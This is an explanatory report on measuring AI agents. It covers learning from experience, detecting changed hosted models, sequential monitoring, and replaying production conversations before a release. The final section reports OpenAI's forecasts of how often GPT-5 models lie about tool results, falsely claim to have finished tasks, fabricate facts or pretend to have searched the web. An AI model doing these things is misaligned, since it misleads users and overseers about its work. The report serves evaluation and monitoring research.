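An agent's success rate can rise along the stream because it is learning or because the later tasks are easier. To separate the two, testers need to run the same agent on the same tasks again, emptying its memory before each one. Suppose a refund agent succeeds on 60% of the first 50 tasks and 72% of the last 50. If its success rate still rises from 60% to 70% without memory, experience accounts for only two of the 12 points.

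### Transfer and forgetting

Let R(i, j) be the agent's success rate on task group j after it has learned from groups 1 to i. R(0, j) is its success rate with an empty memory. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, call this table of scores the standard one and trace it to a 2017 paper by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. Here it is with invented numbers for the refund agent:

| | Group 1: damaged goods | Group 2: gift returns | Group 3: split payments |
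|---|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| After group 1 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| After group 2 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| After group 3 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

With T groups, the usual measures are:

backward transfer = average over j = 1 to T − 1 of [R(T, j) − R(j, j)]

forward transfer = average over j = 2 to T of [R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j)]

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier group with the score just after the agent learned that group. Here it is [(0.58 − 0.70) + (0.60 − 0.65)] / 2 = −0.085, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier groups help with a group the agent hasn't yet learned from. Here it is [(0.61 − 0.55) + (0.54 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.05.

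The empty-memory row shows whether the agent still does better than it did without notes, which backward transfer doesn't measure. Success on gift returns fell by five points but is still above its starting level. Success on damaged goods fell below its starting level, so for those requests the shop would now do better to delete the agent's notes. A shop that watched only the average over all three groups wouldn't notice this, because that average still rose from 0.55 to 0.61.

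Filling the whole table for ten groups of 50 tasks takes 5,500 test runs, compared with 500 runs for one pass through the stream. The agent must not learn from the test runs. The results are also noisy. With 50 tasks per group and one run of each, the standard error of that −0.085 could be as large as 0.07, although repeating the same tasks usually makes it smaller.

### Gains over an agent with no experience

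*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has five streams of 100 tasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. Easier tasks come first, and later tasks often draw on skills the agent practised in earlier ones. After each task, the agent sees the grader's feedback and can write or revise skills. The no-experience control is a set of independent runs in which the researchers reset the agent's history and skills before every task.

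The experiments tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Sequential runs scored higher than independent ones in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and subject, by an average of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, which suggests that it saved records of single tasks instead of general procedures.

The researchers also ran a third version, in which the agent kept its earlier work and feedback in its context but couldn't write skills. The two newer models' average score across law, finance and healthcare was 0.469 for independent runs, 0.585 with retained context, and 0.582 with both retained context and a skill library. The library added nothing on average, though it tended to help on tasks that needed an exact answer. Nearly three-quarters of the gain from retained context came from healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex's rate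 of exact answers rose from 32% to 86%. A jump that large may partly come from the agent learning what form of answer the grader accepts.

The gains were much smaller in *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which combined 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the telecom part of τ²-Bench. *AgentStream* compared five methods of storing experience in three kinds of stream. In separate streams, each benchmark has its own memory. In a sequential stream, one memory carries over from each benchmark to the next. In a mixed stream, tasks from all six benchmarks arrive in random order. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, over the no-experience control, which this study also includes.

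| Model | Separate | Sequential | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
| Average | +1.37 | +0.75 | +0.90 |

How an agent stores experience mattered more in mixed streams. One method, ACE, adds its lessons to the prompt for every task. It gained 2.28 points in separate streams but lost 1.26 in mixed ones, presumably because lessons about coding interfered with customer service tasks. A-Mem retrieves only the notes that seem relevant and gained about two points in both.

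These differences are small compared with the noise. With A-Mem in separate streams, GPT-5.4 averaged 50% on the telecom tasks, with a spread of ±36 points over three task orders. The control scores seem to come from single runs, because on all but one benchmark they are multiples of 2%, which is one task in 50. Every comparison for a model uses the same control score, so one unlucky control run would inflate all of that model's gains.

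### The order of experience

In a pilot test, Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two different orders. An agent with the Clin memory system had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other.

For their main experiment, they first estimated how tasks affect one another by showing three models one task as an example and measuring whether it raised or lowered success on another. They then chose a target task and built histories of 100 tasks, of which 70% were helpful for the target in one condition and 70% were harmful in the other. After every 6 to 12 tasks, they tested the agent on the target again without letting it learn from the test. All eight agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash but had different memory systems.

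Each history began with five helpful warm-up tasks. On coding tasks, all eight agents later fell below their post-warm-up level when the history was mostly harmful, and five did so even when it was mostly helpful. Recent experience had the most influence. In a shorter experiment, five helpful tasks raised every agent's success on the target, and five harmful tasks then reversed part of that gain for five of the eight. When the harmful tasks came first, seven of the eight agents recovered after the helpful ones.

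*PATH-Bench* compares average scores with a no-experience control. On coding, half the memory systems did worse than the same model with no memory, under both kinds of history. To measure transfer, the benchmark compares later tests with a first test that the agent takes before it has any experience.

Its forgetting measure averages only the falls below the post-warm-up score, while a separate measure averages only the rises, so chance alone produces both. An agent with a constant 70% chance of success would show 21 points of forgetting and 21 points of improvement if each score came from a single run. Averaging several runs for each score would make both figures smaller but wouldn't remove them. The difference between the two is more informative. With helpful histories, the HippoRAG-v2 memory system had 10.3 points of improvement and 5.3 of forgetting, a net gain of 5.

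### A hard exam without a control

The *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) has 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in one professional role. In one task, a chip engineer first works out which software fixes affect the company's chips and ends by writing a notice of known defects for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and assignments it doesn't reach count as failures. The agent's memory carries over from one task to the next.

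Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of 17 combinations of model and harness. When it could submit once more after receiving feedback on a failed submission, it cleared 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. With a single submission, it cleared 42.2% of levels and finished 20.0% of tasks.

The exam has no control run without experience, so we can't tell from its scores how much the agent learned. An agent that learned nothing and passed 75% of the levels it reached would clear 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the ladders, which is almost exactly the best system's result. Claude Opus 5 may still have learned something, because later levels have more grading criteria and experience could have kept its pass rate from falling. The CLE Team point out that a matched run, with the memory reset before each ladder, would measure how much retained knowledge contributes.

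### Games with rules that no model has seen

An agent that outperforms a no-experience control may still be using its memory only to recall something it learned in training. To try to rule this out, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times, and a program scores every attempt. The control agent keeps nothing between attempts.

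The table shows normalized scores for two models. The change is the average score on the last two or three attempts minus the average score on the first two or three.

| What the agent keeps between attempts | Kimi K3, average | Kimi K3, change | Claude Opus 5, average | Claude Opus 5, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete histories | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
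| Written lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| A revised prompt and helper program (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Workflows from successful attempts (AWM) | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

This is good evidence of learning, because neither model improved without memory and both improved by more than ten points with complete histories. An average score alone isn't enough, however. With Kimi K3, EvoTest matched the average for complete histories but hardly improved between the early and late attempts, so its lead probably came from very quick learning or a better harness.

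Agents learned more slowly when the characters or layout changed between attempts, even though the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the same game repeated and by 2.2 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points, respectively. Some agents had remembered where a good choice appeared on a menu but not why it was good.

### When stored experience becomes a liability

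Memory can make an agent perform worse than it would without any. Suppose the refund agent normally succeeds on 80% of requests, and its notes raise this to 84%. The shop then cuts its return window to 14 days, but one note still lists 30, and 10% of requests concern goods delivered between 15 and 30 days ago. If the agent relies on the outdated note and gets all of those requests wrong, its success rate falls to 0.9 × 84% = 75.6%. A copy with no notes has to look up the current policy each time, and could stay at 80%.

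In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of memory systems, Du (2026) warns that recalling outdated information can be worse than recalling nothing. One bad entry can also affect many later decisions, because the agent acts on it and then records the result as further experience. Du also describes an agent that repeatedly summarizes its history until it loses a rare but critical instruction, such as never to call the production database directly.

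*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) has agents learn skills on one version of GitLab, Magento or WordPress, then tests them on another version or theme of the same software. The 355 tasks keep the same goals and grading. With a method called ASI, which saves skills as small programs, success fell from 53.65% on the old version to 41.84% on the new one. When pop-ups also blocked the new pages until the agent dealt with them, success fell to 15.79%.

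Outdated skills probably caused only part of this drop. On the new version, agents using ASI called a saved skill about once every ten tasks. Even if every call had turned a success into a failure, the loss would have been about 10 points, less than the 11.8 observed. Some useful skills may have gone unused after the change, and the new version may be harder. Pop-ups also lowered success to 24.43% on the old version, where the skills were still up to date. The main results lack a no-experience control, an agent run on both versions without saved skills. The effect of outdated skills would be how much more success fell for agents with saved skills than for this control.

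A memory can also be wrong from the start. In one of the Learn2Play games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single failed combination, an agent using EvoTest added a rule to its prompt to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. It then had no reason to try the combination that would have shown the rule was wrong. Li and colleagues suggest linking each stored rule to the attempts behind it, so that an agent can check how much evidence supports it. A refund agent's note could likewise record the date and the version of the policy it came from.

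Filtering memories before use can help too. Yang and colleagues added a step that checks each retrieved item against the current task, then keeps it, condenses it or ignores it. This reduced forgetting in every condition for the three memory systems they tried. But one of them, AutoSkill, lost two to three points of average performance on coding tasks, so the filter probably removed some useful experience.

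### Learning, or something else?

Gains in a stream could come from the task order, extra attempts, a longer context or a stronger base model. A matched run without memory controls for the simplest order effect, that later tasks are easier, because both runs contain the same tasks. It doesn't show that the gain would hold in a different order. *ContinualSkillBench* used one arranged order per subject, but a shop's customers won't necessarily send easy requests first.

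Extra attempts can look like learning when a study reports an agent's best result. In Learn2Play, Claude Opus 5 without memory averaged 36.6, but its best attempts averaged 53.4, a 17-point difference that came from playing several times. The second submission in the *Continual Learning Exam* raises a similar problem. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a level would pass 75% of the time with two independent tries, even if it ignored the feedback. The median gain from the second submission was only 5.3 points, so the tries weren't independent, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from the extra try.

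Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents short series of machine-learning research tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. They compared agents that kept their session and files between tasks with agents that started afresh. Experience mostly helped agents get started sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the best solutions from agents with experience scored 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a clearly better final result with experience (by 7.6 points). When the researchers compared equal numbers of submitted solutions, experience still gave Sonnet a 6.5-point advantage in search efficiency, but gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol almost none.

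They also replaced the agents' notes from earlier tasks with notes from an unrelated series. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the relevant and unrelated notes gave similar final gains over having no notes, so those gains can't depend much on facts about the earlier tasks. The notes may help because they contain general advice about running experiments, or because a longer prompt changes how the agent works. Chance could also explain some of the results, since this test covered one series and most of the study's comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

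Keeping old work in the context still counts as learning if the agent does better because of it. The *ContinualSkillBench* result shows that current agents can learn this way without a skill library. This approach is less promising for a shop with 10,000 requests a month, because the full histories of those requests won't fit in any model's context. A system at that scale has to select what to keep, and the other studies show that this selection often goes wrong.

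A stronger base model scores higher without any learning, so the top scorer on a stream benchmark may not be the best learner. In Learn2Play, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0) of 11 models in the same harness, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most between early and late attempts (25.2 points, compared with 23.0 for Claude Opus 5.5). Only comparing the same model with and without experience removes the effect of base model strength.

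The controlled studies together make a fairly strong case that agents can learn from experience, but they don't support a single figure for how much. Carried-over experience raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score by about 6 points out of 100 in *ContinualSkillBench* and by 1.2 in *AgentStream*. The two studies used different tasks, harnesses and feedback. *ContinualSkillBench* gave the agent a grader's verdict after each task. In *AgentStream*, the agent never found out whether its answer was right, so it had to learn from error messages and its own assessment of its work. The difference in feedback could explain much of the gap, but nobody has tested this by changing only the feedback.

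### Feedback from customers

These streams resemble production in that related requests arrive one after another and the memory persists between them. In the mixed streams, the kind of work also changes without notice to the agent. But most of the streams are short, from three to a few hundred tasks, and outside *SkillShift-Bench* the rules stay the same throughout.

The largest difference is that a grader usually gives feedback immediately, and that feedback is usually correct. None of these studies deliberately delayed feedback or made it wrong. *AgentStream* comes closest to a setting where feedback is missing, and its gains were the smallest among the controlled studies that report success rates across many kinds of task.

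Feedback in a shop can arrive weeks late. If a bank takes 30 days to report a disputed refund, a shop that gets 10,000 requests a month will handle about 10,000 more before the agent learns of its mistake. By then, the agent may have saved the faulty procedure as a skill because nothing seemed to go wrong.

Feedback may also never arrive, and whether it does depends on the kind of error. If an agent has the outdated 30-day note, customers will probably object when it wrongly refuses a refund, but they rarely complain about a refund they weren't entitled to.

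Complaints can also be misleading. Suppose the agent refuses 1,000 requests, 950 of them correctly. If 10% of the correctly refused customers complain and 60% of the wrongly refused ones do, the shop receives 95 complaints about correct decisions and 30 about wrong ones. An agent that treats every complaint as a correction would learn the wrong lesson from 76% of them.

A shop can run the no-experience control on its own requests by sending a random share of them to a copy of the agent with an empty memory. Staff would then grade a sample of responses from both copies against the current policy, without relying on complaints. Detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 84% would take about 1,440 graded requests from each copy. If the copy with the empty memory starts to do better, the stored notes are making the agent worse overall.

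## Repeating tests over months: new tasks and changed models

Suppose a refund agent scores 80% in March and 72% in September. If the shop wrote new test tasks in between, the September tasks may be harder. If it reused the March tasks, the company that hosts the model may have changed it. To distinguish these causes, a tester has to keep either the agent or the tasks the same. Testing an unchanged agent on new tasks shows how well it handles unfamiliar work, while repeating the same tasks with a hosted agent shows whether the agent has changed.

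### Benchmarks that keep adding tasks

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved when its training data was collected. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, used this idea to build SWE-bench-Live, a version of the SWE-bench programming test that can grow without manual work:

1. A program searches popular Python projects for problem reports from January 2024 or later that a developer has fixed. The fix must also have changed the project's tests.
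2. A language-model agent installs the project as it stood before the fix. It can use only software released by that date, because newer versions often break the installation.
3. The project's tests run before and after the human fix. The task stays in if at least one failing test starts to pass and repeated runs agree.

The initial release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. By June 2025, SWE-bench-Live (2025) listed 1,565 tasks from 164 projects and planned monthly updates.

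Whether a task is new depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, so its training data could include many of the 2024 fixes. SWE-rebench (2026), a similar benchmark, flags any result that includes tasks created before the model's release. The rule is cautious because training data usually ends some months before release, but it leaves a new model without an unflagged score until the next batch of tasks. For example, GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, so its result on the February tasks is flagged.

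That February edition had 57 tasks, and each model attempted them five times. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%, then GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 with 62.8% each. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The leaderboard gives Claude's score a standard error of 0.66 points, which seems to cover only variation between runs. Claude solved 34 tasks on every attempt and 17 on none, so a different set of 57 similar tasks could easily have changed its score by 6 points.

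Meanwhile, the original fixed set now leaves little room to measure further improvement. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a now-archived leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 reached 97% in September 2026, failing only 15 of 500 tasks. The next two models were within four tasks of it.

### Why scores are lower on new tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness on two benchmarks with the same settings. It solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the newer SWE-bench-Live. They suspect that agents have overfitted to the older benchmark, but there are other possible explanations.

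A different harness isn't one of them here because they kept it fixed, but many comparisons don't. Raj and colleagues cite a drop between the two benchmarks as evidence of contamination, but they don't name the agent or harness behind it. On SWE-rebench, Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% in January 2026 and 58.5% on newer tasks in February. Between those editions, the organizers also removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped an 80-step limit and added descriptions of some functions that the tests call. We can't tell from the two scores how much of the rise came from the harness and how much from the tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores on the same tasks rose significantly after Epoch AI upgraded its harness and token limits, so it reran key models and now labels results by version.

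The evidence for memorisation is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22.96% of the new tasks from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects. That four-point difference has a standard error of about three points, so it could be due to chance. Even if it is real, familiarity with a project explains little of the 24-point gap. The model could still have memorised individual solutions from the older benchmark, which have been public for longer.

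Task difficulty could affect scores a great deal. The agent solved 48% of tasks where the human fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% where the fix touched three or more files. If it solved 48% of small tasks and 8% of large ones, it would score 43% on a benchmark with 88% small tasks and 19% on one with 28% small tasks. The mix would have to differ that much for difficulty to explain the whole gap. People had also screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for clarity, while SWE-bench-Live relies on automatic checks.

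Success rates were fairly stable across tasks dating from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, so newer problems weren't noticeably harder. This is also some evidence against memorisation, which should have made the early 2024 tasks easier than those from 2025.

A tester could separate these explanations by running two models with different training dates on two batches of tasks, using the same harness for every run. The scores below are invented.

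| | Tasks from 2024 | Tasks from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on data up to 2023 | 40% | 35% |
| Model trained on data up to 2025 | 60% | 45% |

The older model can't have been trained on either batch, so its five-point drop reflects harder tasks. The newer model drops 15 points, and memorisation could account for the extra ten. This assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores equally, which would be more plausible if the batches were matched by project and size of fix. If the older model's score still dropped after matching, that would suggest that the work itself had changed. With 300 tasks per batch, the standard error of the ten-point difference could be as large as 5.6 points, so a reliable test needs more tasks than most monthly editions contain.

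### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known test of a changing hosted model, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. OpenAI had labelled these as separate versions, so the study measured announced updates rather than silent ones.

Business Insider reported that, in an early test, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version. But every number in that test was prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing, and that the model's behaviour had changed rather than its capability.

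The revised study also included 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy on the balanced set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If the March version still recognized 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, so it was probably not guessing. The two groups probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in their range, of which more than four in five are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently find only easy factors. The June version mostly did not follow the instruction to work step by step, and the average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

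The coding result was more clearly about format. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. Without this extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. A format change can also improve results, as it did for an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. GPT-4's success rate there rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the March version often gave answers in a form that the harness couldn't parse.

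Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes still break products. If a refund agent writes the right amount in the wrong format, the customer doesn't get the refund. An engineer can fix the format in an afternoon but can't fix a model that no longer understands the refund policy. Scoring both the raw output and the extracted answer shows which problem the shop has.

Tests on only two dates also can't show when between them a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that asked ChatGPT the same questions every month, and some of them every day.

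### Detecting a different model behind the same name

Running graded tasks is an expensive way to detect a model update. Several research groups have instead looked for cheaper statistical tests of whether an API (the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model) still returns the same distribution of responses.

One approach, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares text from an API with text from a trusted copy of the model. The researchers collected about ten responses to each of 25 prompts from each source. Their test counts how often two responses have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. If responses from the same source agree much more than responses from different sources, the models probably differ. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the responses between the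 two sources many times and count how often an equally large difference appears. The test detected a range of modifications with a median power of 77.4%. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in summer 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

Token probabilities contain more information than the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and requested one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They averaged each token's log probability over repeated requests, then compared two periods:

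S = average over tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

This method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities the method needs.

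Hourly checks on 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, nearly all in open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints triggered an alarm. The true number of changes is unknown, because the providers asked about earlier alarms either didn't reply or wouldn't share details.

Two newer methods need only the model's text output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens almost tie. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one appears. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

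*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tells models apart by asking simple questions, such as picking a number from a list, because models differ in which answers they give most often. Five questions, asked 50 times each, reliably distinguished 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Estimated audit costs, available for four models, ranged from $0.003 to $0.048.

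A dishonest provider could recognize such odd prompts and send them to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but the test requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models.

An alarm from any of these tests means that responses have changed, but the agent may be worse, better or just as good. Miao and colleagues found that altered settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same. The tests can also miss a change, especially if only some requests go to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when a substitute model supplied 20% of responses, a text-comparison test detected it only about 5% of the time, no better than the test's false-alarm rate. Real faults can affect a similarly small share of requests. According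 to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded at most 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and went undetected for weeks. If the affected requests had failed 20 percentage points more often, the overall success rate would have fallen by only about three points.

### Finding a fall from 80% to 77%

To find a three-point fall with graded tasks, a tester needs a lot of runs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent runs in each period is

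n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. With 80% and 77%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

So the shop needs about 2,900 runs before the change and as many after. Detecting a fall to 70% would take a tenth as many, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

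Running the same tasks in both periods can reduce this considerably. Tasks that pass both times or fail both times say nothing about a change, so the noise comes only from tasks whose result flips. If d is the share that flip in either direction, and δ is the net fall, the number of tasks is

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

In the ChatGPT study, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions changed, and its accuracy fell by about four points. If 12% of the shop's tasks change result, with 7.5% getting worse and 4.5% getting better, the shop needs about 1,040 tasks to detect the net drop of three points, with each task run once before the model changes and once after.

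The saving depends on the agent being fairly consistent on each task. If every task had the same chance of success and every run were independent, about 34% of results would flip by chance, and the formula would again give 2,900. If the shop only wants to know whether the agent has changed on a fixed set of tasks, it could run about 100 tasks ten times each instead of the 1,040, but it would learn much less about other requests.

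Even the paired test is too expensive to run every day. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.12 per task on SWE-rebench, so 1,040 runs would cost about $1,160. A sensible compromise is to check the model's responses daily for a few cents and run the graded tasks after an alarm. The shop still needs to run graded tests occasionally without an alarm, because a tool or the harness can change while the model stays the same.

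### Testing every day

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A team that ran a fresh test every day would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days, and would expect about 18 in a year. Pooling each day's results with the earlier ones and testing again doesn't solve the problem, because every repeated test is another chance for a false alarm.

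At the 5% level, the hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints would have produced about 227 false alarms a day. Chauvin and colleagues therefore required a shift to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and to meet a minimum absolute size. That threshold is practical, but they don't derive a false-alarm rate from it.

A sequential test is designed for repeated looks. One of the oldest is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which dates from 1954 and which Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying. To watch for a fall from 80% to 77%, the shop keeps a running total that starts at zero:

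- Each failure adds ln(0.23 / 0.20) = 0.140.
- Each success subtracts 0.038, which is the size of ln(0.77 / 0.80).
- If the total would drop below zero, it stays at zero.

While the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the successes slightly outweigh the failures, so the total keeps returning towards zero. At 77%, the total tends to climb. With an alarm threshold of 5 and 100 independent runs a day, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every year and a half and an average of 15 days to detect the fall. A lower threshold would detect the fall sooner but raise more false alarms. The calculation also assumes that the normal rate is known to be 80%, so the shop needs a large baseline before it starts.

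### A stable core and a refreshed part

All of these comparisons need a test set that stays the same, but the shop's work changes. After a year, the set may have no questions about furniture, and its answers may still assume a 30-day return window. A shop that replaces the whole set each quarter keeps it current but can no longer tell whether a lower score comes from the agent or from the new tasks.

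The usual way out is to keep most of the tasks and replace the rest regularly with recent requests. Say the shop has 1,000 core tasks and draws 100 new ones every month. The two scores together suggest where to look first:

| Core tasks | Recent tasks | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score falls | The model, the harness or a shared tool |
| Score is steady | Score falls | New kinds of request, or a harder batch |
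| Score falls | Score is steady | Core answers that are out of date |
| Score rises | Score is steady | Changes to the agent that help only on the core |

The last row is a risk because staff see the core tasks every month and adjust the agent's instructions after each failure.

The recent tasks measure changes much less precisely. With 100 new tasks a month and a success rate near 80%, the difference between two months has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the shop can reliably detect only changes of at least about 16 points. Pooling several months makes slow changes easier to detect but sudden ones slower to show up.

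A reference agent can show whether a new batch is harder. The shop runs an open-weight model on its own computers, with a fixed harness and saved copies of the tools, and tests it on every batch. If the reference agent drops from 60% to 52% and the refund agent drops from 80% to 72%, the batch is probably harder. If the reference agent stays at 60% while the refund agent drops, the refund agent has more likely changed. This works best when both agents tend to fail the same tasks, so a very weak reference model is of little use.

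The core tasks also need maintenance. When the return window changes, staff have to correct the affected answers and regrade the saved results from earlier months, or the score will jump even if the agent hasn't changed. An old run that approved a refund on day 20 was right under the old policy but can't show what the agent would do under the new one, so those tasks have to leave the historical comparison and start a new series. Before retiring any other core task, the shop should run it alongside its replacement for at least one round to measure how much of the next change in score comes from the swap.

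## Replaying production traffic before a release

A developer that has logs of real conversations can test a new model on those instead of writing test tasks. In a replay, the developer reruns a large random sample of past conversations with the new model and estimates how often the model will misbehave in production. After the release, the developer can compare the estimate with the actual rate. Few of the experiments so far allowed that comparison.

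OpenAI has published the most detailed trial of this method, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
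3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the new responses for kinds of bad behaviour that aren't yet on the list, and add them.
5. Have another model grade every response for each behaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
6. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For example, a customer reports a cracked lamp, the old refund agent asks for the order number, and the customer sends it. The replay keeps those three messages, and the new model writes the fourth. The grader judges only that response. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

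### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for each of the last three models, including harassment, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The data came from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The data did not include business accounts, conversations with attached files, or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

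The rates varied widely, from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4 alone, so the researchers measured error as a ratio:

multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5×. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 has an error of 1.5×. A perfect forecast scores 1×.

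The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses. The last column is the error from assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would stay the same.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Forecast error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
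| Falsely claiming to have finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× | 1.0× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it badly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Chance can't explain the error, because 200,000 responses would contain about 70 cases at the actual rate but only three or four at the forecast rate.

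For a typical behaviour, assuming no change in its rate would have been about as accurate as replay. Over all 20 behaviours, the median GPT-5.4 error was about 1.5× for both methods, and the worst error was 21× for replay and about 5× for assuming no change. The study's planned statistical test also found no advantage for replay (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, but assuming no change is necessarily wrong by at least 1.5× in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

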